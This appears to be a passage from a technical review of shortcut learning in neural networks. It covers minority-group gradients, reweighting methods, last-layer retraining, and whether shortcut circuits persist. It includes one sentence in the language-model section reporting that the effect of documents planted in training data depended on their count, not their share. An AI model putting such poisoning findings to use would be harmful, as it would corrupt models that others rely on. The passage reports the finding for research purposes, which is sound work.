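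Differences between the groups can also arise without a new circuit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses how margins change at the start of training. The growth of the majority's margin always slows, while the growth of the minority's margin can speed up if the shortcut feature is strong enough. This asymmetry depends only on the strengths of the two features.

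### Two limits of the measurements

Chou and Hoang computed both gradients on held-out examples, not on the training examples that changed the weights. Held-out and training examples give similar results if the network treats new minority examples like those it trained on. But if it has memorised its minority training examples, the measured ratio can be high even though the minority no longer has much influence on training.

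Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results for the one-layer networks at r = 0.9, because their held-out values match those expected where the training gradients cancel. It is harder to rule out for the two-layer networks that failed. Measuring the same ratio on the minority examples in the training set would show whether memorisation is the explanation.

The ratio is also of limited use in successful runs, where it compares two small quantities. At large margins, an example's residual is about e^(−margin), so the ratio of two residuals depends only on the difference between their margins. Suppose minority examples have a margin of 10 and majority examples a margin of 12.8. The residuals are about 0.000045 and 0.0000028, a ratio of about 16. Both groups are almost perfectly fitted, so this ratio would be weak evidence of what drove the network to the core rule thousands of epochs earlier.

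Some networks fell back to the shortcut after succeeding, so the mean of 16.8 (standard deviation 12.7) also combines networks in different states. A better test would be to measure the ratio just before each network leaves the shortcut, especially if it were compared with the ratio in networks that stay on the shortcut at the same point in training.

### Tasks with three labels

Chou and Hoang also trained networks to predict the remainder when the sum of the five numbers is divided by 3. The label is 0, 1 or 2, and the shortcut is the remainder of either the first or the largest number. A random guess is right a third of the time, so the shortcut is uninformative at r = 0.33 instead of 0.5. At r = 0.15, the shortcut is usually wrong, but it is still informative because it indicates which label is unlikely. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30, with a weight decay of 0.1.

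| Layers | Heads per layer | First number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 | Largest number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 0 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

With the first number as the shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the data was skewed in one direction, 90% when it was skewed in the other, and 0% when it was not skewed. The pattern held at the higher weight decay of 0.4, with success rates of 57%, 60% and 0%, respectively.

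Depth did not help when the shortcut was the largest number. The smallest network had the best result, succeeding in half of its runs at r = 0.5, while no two-layer configuration succeeded in more than 8 of 30. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal, but they note that two-layer networks never did better on uninformative data than on skewed data in their four main tasks.

### How far the loss can fall with the shortcut alone

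Chou and Hoang suggest that one group of examples saturates in the three-label tasks too, either those where the shortcut is right or those where it is wrong. The following calculation, which is not theirs, tests this for the first-number task.

Suppose that a network uses only the first number's remainder. It gives a probability of p to that label and, since nothing distinguishes the other two, (1 − p)/2 to each of them. The average loss is

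−r ln p − (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/2),

which is lowest at p = r. At r = 0.15, the lowest possible loss is

−0.15 ln 0.15 − 0.85 ln 0.425 ≈ 1.01.

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Guessing gives a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the shortcut reduces the loss by less than a tenth.

| r | Loss where shortcut is right | Loss where shortcut is wrong | Average loss | Successful runs (2 layers, 2 heads) |
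|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 28 |
| 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 27 |

At r = 0.15, the larger group is the 85% of examples on which the shortcut is wrong. The first number rules out at most one of their three labels and can't distinguish the other two. Using that number alone, a network's average loss on the larger group could not fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even if it ignored the smaller group entirely, so the larger group cannot saturate on the shortcut. By comparison, in the two-label task at r = 0.9, the majority's loss at the balance point is about 0.11.

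The result at r = 0.5 is also hard to explain under the saturation hypothesis. The two groups are the same size, so their gradients must be equally large wherever training stalls. Chou and Hoang associate this 1:1 ratio with failure on balanced parity data, yet 27 of 30 networks succeeded. Chou and Hoang did not report gradient measurements for this task, so the ratio during training could have differed from 1:1.

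Saturation could not explain how the network began to learn the core rule, even if one group saturates later, as a supporter of the hypothesis could argue. That group would saturate only once the network uses more than the first number, and by then the network would already have learned part of the rule.

The skewed-data account fits these results better. If the three remainders are equally spaced points on a circle, the average cosine of the angle between the label and the first number's remainder is

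r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1/2) = (3r − 1)/2.

This value is −0.275 at r = 0.15, zero at r = 1/3 and 0.25 at r = 0.5. The two skewed datasets therefore give clues of about the same strength, and their success rates were also about the same. A network can use either clue without any group saturating.

These results do not show how the network uses the clue. The network might learn part of the core rule from the clue, as in a staircase, or learning the shortcut might simply make some weights grow. The skewed-data account also does not explain the weak results for the largest-number shortcut or the 11 one-layer, one-head networks that learned the first-number task from uninformative data.

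### Giving minority examples more weight

A more direct test than changing r is to keep the data the same and give minority examples more weight in the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that sampling them more often has the same average effect.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test a method of this kind, called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO raises the weight of groups with high loss, so training concentrates on the group that is doing worst. The table compares its worst-group test accuracy with that of ordinary training.

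| Training conditions | Waterbirds, ordinary / group DRO | CelebA, ordinary / group DRO | MNLI, ordinary / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the training set is fitted | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Group DRO helped a lot when the network could not fit every training example or when training stopped before it had. Once the network had fitted every example, group DRO made little difference on CelebA and MNLI, because almost no loss was left to reweight. It still gained 17 percentage points on Waterbirds, so the path training takes can matter even when both methods fit the training set.

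Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights, sampling each group equally often. After tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MNLI it fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training emphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

*Just Train Twice* uses a similar approach but doesn't need group labels for the training set. It trains one network briefly, collects the examples that network misclassifies, then trains a second network on data where those examples appear more often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The method still needs group labels for the validation data to choose its settings.

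Two further tests help to show what the extra weight does:

- The researchers replaced each misclassified Waterbirds image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, almost unchanged, so the gain did not depend on selecting the particular images with large errors.
- They updated the set of misclassified images during the second round of training. Accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with one every 50. Following the network's current errors closely worked less well than keeping extra weight on a stable set.

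*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar gain on Waterbirds, from 57.3% to 80.8%, by rebalancing towards examples that a detection method flagged. The result comes from a single run, and the method flagged about twice as many examples as there were true minority examples.

These experiments are good evidence that the weight given to minority examples can affect which rule a network uses. But the extra weight was present from the start of training, as it was in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so these results don't show what makes a network abandon a shortcut it has already learned.

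### Why the effect of weighting fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that giving one class extra weight has less effect as training continues. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear relationship to the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting values (78%).

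The result of Soudry and colleagues on large margins suggests why. At a large margin m, an example with weight w contributes about

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

to the gradient. Extra weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, this is about 5.5, which matters a great deal at a margin of 3 but very little once margins are much larger. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide a formal account of the fading based on the same bias towards large margins.

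An L2 penalty restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the explanation, because an L2 penalty limits the size of the weights and dropout doesn't. Batch normalisation also preserved some of the effect, for reasons that remain unclear.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Changing r in the parity tasks also changes which examples the network trains on, so this change, rather than the gradients, could explain Chou and Hoang's results. However, the effect of weighting fades only after the network fits its training set. Weighting could still matter while the network gets the minority examples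 wrong, which is when the saturation hypothesis requires it to have an effect.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why re-weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

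They reproduce this in a two-layer linear model with squared error, where R is the number of examples in a common class divided by the number in a rare one. The delay between learning the first and last distinctions, relative to the time needed for the first, is

- √R − 1 with ordinary training
- √2 × √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1 with weights proportional to 1/√(class size).

At R = 10, these are 2.16 and 0.13. The first grows without limit as the imbalance increases, while the second never exceeds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Both versions of the model reach the same final outputs on the training set.

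The model explains why weighting can change how soon a network learns something without changing the solution it finally reaches. But the model concerns rare classes, and in it each training example has its own freely adjustable representation, so it can't show whether the network would use a shortcut or the core rule on new examples.

### Weighting that starts late

Some methods change the class weights partway through training. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) first trains a network without extra weight on rare classes, then lowers the learning rate and gives those classes more weight. *From SMOTE to Mixup for Deep Imbalanced Classification* (2023) explains that waiting helps because weighting from the start can make a network overfit the rare classes early and do worse than with ordinary training.

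This is close to the intervention needed to test the saturation hypothesis, but it does not isolate the minority gradient. The learning rate changes at the same time as the weights, and the task has rare classes but no separate shortcut and core rule.

### Rescaling the gradient after the shortcut is learned

Chou and Hoang say that direct causal interventions remain future work. The most useful one would change only the minority's training gradient, after the network has learned the shortcut:

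1. Train a two-layer, two-head parity network at r = 0.9 until it is right on nearly all held-out majority examples and wrong on nearly all held-out minority examples.
2. Make identical copies, including the optimiser's internal state.
3. Multiply the gradient of every minority training example by a different factor w in each copy. Keep the data, the order of the examples, the learning rate and weight decay the same.
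4. Record how long each copy takes to learn the core rule, if it does.

The two-weight model gives an idea of what to expect. Multiplying the minority's gradient by w has the same effect as changing the minority share from λ to

wλ / (1 − λ + wλ),

apart from the overall size of the steps. The table starts from λ = 0.1.

| w | Effective minority share | Best probability for the shortcut's label | Push towards core rule |
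|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the minority gradient causes the change, copies trained with a minority weight of w = 3 should stop using the shortcut sooner than unchanged copies, and those with w = 1/3 should stop later or not at all. If weight decay causes it, the timing should change little. Moderate values of w are best, because w = 9 gives the shortcut no advantage in the weighted loss and w = 0 removes everything the network could learn from the minority.

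The experiment should measure accuracy on both training and held-out minority examples, because extra weight could also speed up memorisation, in which case only training accuracy would rise quickly. It should also introduce the new weight gradually, because adaptive optimisers can take disruptive steps when gradients suddenly increase. Chou and Hoang used one such optimiser, AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so changing w would not change the decay itself.

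The comparison needs copies from many different starting networks because the timing varied so much between successful runs. It would also be less useful for separating the saturation and skewed-data accounts. Under both, extra weight on the minority could help once the network has learned the shortcut, because those examples contain the information the shortcut lacks.

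## Is the shortcut circuit replaced or kept?

As a network learns the core rule, training could dismantle the circuit that computed the shortcut, leave it in place beside a new one, or reuse parts of it for the core rule. The outcome affects how easily the network can return to the shortcut later. Rescaling the minority's gradient could show what pushes the network towards the core rule, but not which of these outcomes occurs.

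### What accuracy curves and ablations can distinguish

Accuracy alone can't separate these outcomes. In the two-weight model from the first section, the margin is b + a on majority examples and b − a on minority examples, where a is the strength of the shortcut and b is the strength of the core rule. If b is 5 and a is 1, the margins are 6 and 4. Accuracy is 100% in both groups, even though the shortcut still contributes to every answer. The margins are more informative because half the difference between them is a.

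The accuracy curves give weak evidence about what happens to the shortcut circuit. If majority accuracy dips while minority accuracy rises, the network may be losing the shortcut before the core rule can take over. If majority accuracy doesn't dip, the curves are consistent with all three outcomes.

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a network and measure the effect. Here, they would need to find the parts that carry the shortcut while the network still relies on it, then remove the same parts after the network has learned the core rule.

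| Outcome | Majority examples after removal | Minority examples after removal | Can a simple classifier still read the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantled | little change | little change | hardly |
| Kept beside a new circuit | accuracy holds, margins shrink | accuracy holds, margins grow | yes |
| Shared parts | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | usually |

Training may also dismantle the old circuit and reuse its neurons for something new, which would look like sharing in this test. Chou and Hoang's criterion for a robust head has the same ambiguity. The last column also needs careful interpretation, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

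### Boolean tasks with rules of chosen complexity

The most detailed evidence that networks keep the shortcut comes from Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*. They built tasks in which they could set the complexity of both the core rule and the shortcut. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core rule computes the label from one set of these values, the shortcut computes its answer from a separate set, and the remaining values are random. The two rules give the same answer on a share r of the examples.

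Both rules are parities in one version and staircase sums like that of Abbe and colleagues in the other. Each staircase sum is reduced to +1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise. In the main experiments, r was 0.9. The parity shortcut used 4 values and its core rule 10, while the staircase shortcut used 7 and its core rule 14. The network had two layers and 100 hidden neurons and, like LaBonte and Muthukumar's, trained on new examples at every step.

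After each epoch, Qiu and colleagues froze the network and fitted two linear classifiers to the outputs of its last hidden layer, one to predict the core rule's answer and one to predict the shortcut's. They used up to 2,000 examples for fitting and up to 2,000 others for testing. Both sets contained equal numbers of majority and minority examples, so one rule's answer did not predict the other's. This procedure, called decoding, measures how much the hidden layer represents each rule, regardless of the network's own answers.

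The network learned the core rule even at r = 0.99, given enough training. But when r was high, the classifier could still decode the shortcut from the hidden layer long afterwards, and the neurons that carried it kept large weights. Penalizing the weights did not change this. When r was about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core rule.

The two rules also ended up in different neurons, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. Almost all neurons that had learned the shortcut early continued to respond to its values. The neurons that later computed the core rule had not learned the shortcut at the start. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

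Qiu and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a neuron dominated by the shortcut gets no gradient towards the core rule. The shortcut therefore uses up part of the network's capacity, and a small network may never learn the core rule. For the other neurons, the gradient is 4r(1 − r) times its value without a shortcut, which is 36% at r = 0.9 and 4% at r = 0.99.

This design favours separation because the two rules use different input values, unlike in Chou and Hoang's tasks. In the staircase version, the network learned both rules at the same time, so there was no single moment when one could have replaced the other.

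### Why training can preserve the shortcut

Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a loss that has the same form as the two-weight model. For any given strength b of the core rule, the best strength a of the shortcut is the one at which the two groups' pulls balance:

r × (majority residual) = (1 − r) × (minority residual).

When b is zero, this gives ln(r/(1 − r)), as in the first section. As b grows, both residuals shrink together. Solving the equation shows that the best value of a falls, but only to half its starting value.

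| r | Best a when b = 0 | b = 2 | b = 5 | Limit for large b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.33 | 2.30 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the shortcut's strength goes to zero as the core rule's strength goes to infinity, but their equation gives a limit of half the original value. The correction strengthens their main point that a network can keep a strong shortcut after it has learned the core rule. It also fits their experiments, in which the shortcut persisted at high r and faded when r was near 0.6.

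Weight decay changes the result only slightly in this model. With an L2 penalty that holds b at 5, the best value of a at r = 0.9 is about 0.92 instead of 1.11. Without a penalty, b keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of training time, as Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies. The shortcut's share of the output therefore shrinks, even though the shortcut itself does not weaken.

### Retraining only the last layer

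If the network keeps both rules, changing how the last layer combines them should be enough to correct its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

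| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well, but in the networks trained on skewed data, a misleading background often overrode the information about the bird.

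The network in the last row trained on no minority examples, so their gradients can't have built its bird features. Pretraining on other images probably supplied most of them. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random starting weights fail to learn the core feature of Waterbirds, the bird, at all.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that had not been pretrained. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, the shortcut, and a harder object in its bottom half, the core feature, which determined the label. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier could read the core feature from the network almost as well as from one trained without the shortcut. When they agreed in every image, the network's own worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier could still read the core feature well if it was a digit or an item of clothing, but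 not if it was a car or a truck. A few minority examples therefore seem to matter most when the core feature is much harder than the shortcut.

Their correction method, deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size and keeps the rest of the network fixed. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes this kind of retraining as the state of the art for worst-group accuracy.

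Qiu and colleagues found that, on their parity task, the average last-layer weight of core neurons was 1.6 times that of shortcut neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on data with the original skew raised the ratio to only 3.6. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* likewise attributes the method's success mainly to balanced groups. It finds no improvement over ordinary training when the retraining data is as skewed as the training set. The two-weight model predicts this pattern, because the best strength for the shortcut is zero only on balanced data.

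### Evidence for neurons that carry both features

The strongest challenge to a clean separation comes from medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, confirmed that last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%. They then applied it to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, coloured patches appeared beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

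Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the group with the lowest accuracy. The lowest group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, less than the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without a patch.

Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can't separate these two responses, because it can only change the weight of the neuron's whole output. However, the evidence consists of selected images, and Le and colleagues did not measure how common these neurons were.

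Qiu and colleagues report little overlap in networks trained on natural images. On Waterbirds, they found 135 neurons with large weights after retraining the last layer to classify birds and 72 after retraining it to classify backgrounds, with 6 in both sets. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 5. On CelebA, the overlap was 12, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The overlaps are small mainly because each classifier used few neurons, so they don't show that training kept the features separate.

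Decoding still worked without the shared neurons, which is better evidence for partial separation. On Waterbirds, removing them reduced the decoding score from 0.834 to 0.779 for birds and from 0.826 to 0.816 for backgrounds.

### Which layers carry the shortcut

Last-layer retraining tests only one place where a shortcut could be. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four types of image network into six blocks each. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean data, where the shortcut carried no information, and one on skewed data. The two networks shared some blocks, which learned from only one of the datasets. The researchers could then measure how the error on clean test images changed when only certain blocks had learned from skewed data.

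The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 with a digit watermark. The main results are for the stronger of two skews, in which 127 of every 128 training images followed the shortcut by design.

Training the last layer on clean data and all earlier blocks on skewed data removed 67–88% of the extra error from skewed training. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The measured 67% reduction in this gap implies an error of about 7.4% when only the last layer is trained on clean data. Most of the core information was therefore still available to the last layer, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues, but the earlier layers had lost some of it.

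In the reverse arrangement, only the last layer learned from skewed data, which produced almost none of the extra error on Waterbirds and CIFAR-10. A skewed last layer therefore does little harm unless the layers before it make the shortcut easy to use. Which blocks contributed most depended on the shortcut. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of this effect for watermarks, and the fifth accounted for 59% on CelebA.

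No single block explained the whole effect. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave each block clean data in turn while the others learned from skewed data. The reductions in error added up to 144% of the total. This would happen if the shortcut passed through several blocks in sequence, so that interrupting it at any one of them removed much of the same error. An ablation confined to one layer could still miss a surviving shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov compare networks after different kinds of training, so their term "forgetting" refers to a difference from a clean network, not necessarily a loss over time.

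### Word order and hierarchical grammar

Transformers that learn grammar can also change rules late in training. Turning "The newt that can swim does laugh" into a question requires moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, which gives "Does the newt that can swim laugh?" A simpler rule, based on word order, moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the newt that swim does laugh?" Both rules work for a sentence with only one auxiliary, such as "The newt does laugh".

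In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data that fits both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules differ. Accuracy on these sentences kept improving long after accuracy on sentences like those in training had levelled off. Networks of intermediate depth did best. The word-order rule made no errors on the training questions, so errors on minority examples can't have caused the change.

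In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that sentences with embedded clauses lead networks to the hierarchical rule, while simpler sentences lead them to the word-order rule. The complex sentences can do this without contradicting the word-order rule for questions. In part of the training data, the network only has to repeat statements, and repeating those with embedded clauses can still teach it about their structure.

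When networks were trained on a mixture of simple and complex sentences, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and the rest remained unstable. The unstable runs suggest that both rules remained available to the network, but accuracy on test sentences can't show whether it kept two circuits or repeatedly rebuilt one.

### In-context learning that appears and fades

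The clearest case of shared parts comes from in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to answer a new question without changing its weights. This ability can appear during training and later fade, a process that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

In one experiment, small transformers received images paired with labels, followed by an image to classify. At first, the networks found the matching image in the input and copied its label. Later, they relied on image-label links stored in their weights, but still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the input. The second strategy eventually dominated.

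The two strategies competed but shared some circuits, so the late change was neither a complete replacement nor a choice between two independent circuits. In this setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own and appeared only because the slower strategy was developing at the same time.

Both strategies gave the right answers during training, so neither is a shortcut in the sense used here. The case shows that a late reorganisation can happen without a group of examples that the earlier strategy gets wrong. It is less useful for predicting what happens when such a group exists.

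### A game between two strategies

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of how the balance between two coexisting subnetworks changes. It treats each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient mainly trains the core subnetwork under the core strategy and the shortcut subnetwork under the shortcut strategy. The payoff is the fall in the example's loss. The strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common, and a few examples switch at random.

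Let α now be the share of examples that follow the core strategy, and let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have received. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how much each strategy also affects the other subnetwork. The payoffs are

- core strategy: (1 + γw₂ − w₁) × [α − γ(1 − α)]
- shortcut strategy: (1 − w₂ − γw₁) × [γα + (1 − α)].

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the shortcut has a head start, with w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4. Each example gets a payoff of 1.18 if all follow the core strategy and 0.59 if all follow the shortcut. But the core strategy has the higher payoff only once about 57% of examples follow it. If all examples start on the shortcut, about 57% would have to switch by chance for the core strategy to take over, whereas only about 43% would have to switch for the shortcut to take over from an all-core state.

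This is why Li and colleagues find that training on the whole dataset at each step leads to the shortcut in the long run. They prove that training on small random batches leads to the core strategy instead if the dataset is large enough. Chance can put many core-strategy examples into the same batch, where they receive the higher payoff even if they are rare overall.

The theory assumes that separate subnetworks already exist, so it can't explain why they form. Experimental support for it is also limited. On coloured digits with r = 0.9, Li and colleagues report test accuracies of 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones. If a tenth of the test images were minority examples, even the full-batch network classified at least 71% of them correctly, so it had learned much of the core rule, contrary to the theorem's long-run prediction.

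Li and colleagues add that a shortcut may be very hard to reverse once its subnetwork has had a lot of training. They also found that random noise in the images increased reliance on colour, which fits the memorisation account.

### When each outcome is likely, and why some networks revert

The evidence for coexistence is strongest when the two rules use different inputs and the network has spare neurons, as in the Boolean tasks. The success of last-layer retraining on natural images also supports coexistence, although the mixed neurons reported by Le and colleagues suggest some sharing. The in-context learning results make sharing more plausible when two strategies need some of the same steps.

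Displacement is more likely when the rules compete for a limited resource, such as each head's fixed total attention. Chou and Hoang measured a fall in attention to the largest number, which is consistent with displacement. However, their measurement is an average over four heads, so one head could still be tracking that number. In modular addition, weight decay removes the memorised components, which is strong evidence of dismantling, but that task has no shortcut.

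A surviving shortcut would make it easy for a network to revert to using it. In the two-weight model at r = 0.9, a network with b = 5 keeps a shortcut strength of about 1.1. If weight decay or an unstable training step then pushes b below 1.1, every minority answer becomes wrong while every majority answer stays right. If the shortcut had disappeared completely, losing the core rule would leave accuracy near 50% in both groups until the network learned the shortcut again.

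When Chou and Hoang's networks relapsed, their performance returned to nearly that of the shortcut, which is consistent with the shortcut having survived. But the networks may instead have relearned it quickly, since it was easy to learn the first time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could save a copy of a successful network shortly before its relapse, disable the parts that had carried the shortcut early in training, and continue training without them. If minority accuracy then fell to about 50% and stayed there for a while, instead of dropping straight to zero, the original relapse probably depended on a shortcut that the network had kept.

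## Do the same dynamics appear in language models and natural data?

The parity tasks have one shortcut, one core rule and a fixed set of minority examples. A language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a huge body of text, so each position is a training example.

Text contains many shortcuts. For example, a verb usually agrees in number with the nearest noun, and a new line often follows a colon. A token can be an exception to one shortcut and fit another, so the minority groups overlap and no single minority share λ describes the data.

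Most examples also appear only once, and memorising the details of a passage lowers the loss only if the passage or a near copy appears again. Memorisation is therefore less useful for removing minority errors, although Feldman's argument about rare types still applies to facts that a model cannot infer from other text.

Finally, the loss on natural text never reaches zero. Suppose 90% of similar contexts continue with one token and 10% with another, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. The best prediction gives the first token a probability of 90%, which leaves a residual of 0.9 whenever the second appears. A network that relies on a shortcut at r = 0.9 has the same residuals. In the parity tasks, learning the core rule would remove these errors, but no rule can remove them here. Large errors on rare tokens may therefore be permanent, and do not by themselves show that the model has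 a better rule left to learn.

Individual tokens can still saturate. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss. At those losses, the model gives the correct token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024. This pattern resembles a saturated majority and a minority with large residuals, except that an unknown part of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

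### How often a rare pattern appears in a batch

Each training step uses a random batch of examples. If a fraction λ of all examples contain a pattern, the probability that a batch of size B contains none of them is (1 − λ)^B. The table gives this probability for batches of 256.

| Share of examples | Average number per batch | Batches with none | Average interval between batches that contain one |
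|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6 | almost 0% | 1 step |
| 1% | 2.56 | 7.6% | 1.1 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.256 | 77% | 4.4 steps |
| 0.01% | 0.0256 | 97.5% | 40 steps |

A pattern found in 0.1% of examples is absent from about 77% of batches. When it does appear, it is usually in only one example, which makes up 0.4% of the batch. The pattern has the right influence on average, but only through occasional, noisy updates. Between these updates, training on other examples can undo some of what the network learned from it.

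Batches for language models are much larger. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or roughly 2.1 million tokens per step. A pattern in 0.1% of tokens would occur about 2,100 times in each batch. A pattern that occurs once per 10 million tokens would be missing from about 81% of batches, but it would still occur some 30,000 times during the run. Real occurrences cluster within documents, so the actual share of batches without the pattern would be higher than 81%.

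A tiny share of a large training set can still be many examples. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that the effect of documents planted in training data depended on their number rather than their share. If natural exceptions behave the same way, their share λ alone will not predict how a language model handles them.

### Outliers with opposing gradients

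Small groups of natural images can pull a network in opposite directions. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at each step. They selected the training images whose loss rose or fell the most in a single step, sorted them by eye into pairs of opposing groups, and tracked 20 images from each group.

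One pair of groups was aeroplanes against a bright blue sky and other objects against a similar sky. If "sky means aeroplane" is the shortcut, the other objects are its minority examples. Early in training, the network learned how often a sky accompanies an aeroplane, which balanced the two groups' gradients. It then became more sensitive to the sky, so a small change in the weights had a large effect on its predictions. Successive steps overshot the balance point, raising the loss on one group and then the other.

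In the two-weight model, if the shortcut feature has strength k, the curvature of the loss along the shortcut at the balance point is k²·r(1 − r). Gradient descent overshoots by a growing amount once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. At r = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happens when k is greater than about 15. With a weaker feature, training would settle at the balance point.

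Rosenfeld and Risteski tested their explanation by showing the network a plain block of sky colour during training. Its internal response to the block grew rapidly at first, then slowly declined as its predictions swung towards and away from "aeroplane". In another network, trained with a learning rate too small to cause overshooting, the responses to such features kept growing.

This is the closest result on natural images to the saturation hypothesis. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that when a feature helps one group and harms the other, the harmed group's gradient grows and pushes the network to rely less on the feature. The learning rate matters here as well as the errors, because the network weakened the feature only when training overshot. They conjecture that the same process might make a network grok or abandon a shortcut. The experiment does not show that the network built a new circuit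 from the minority examples.

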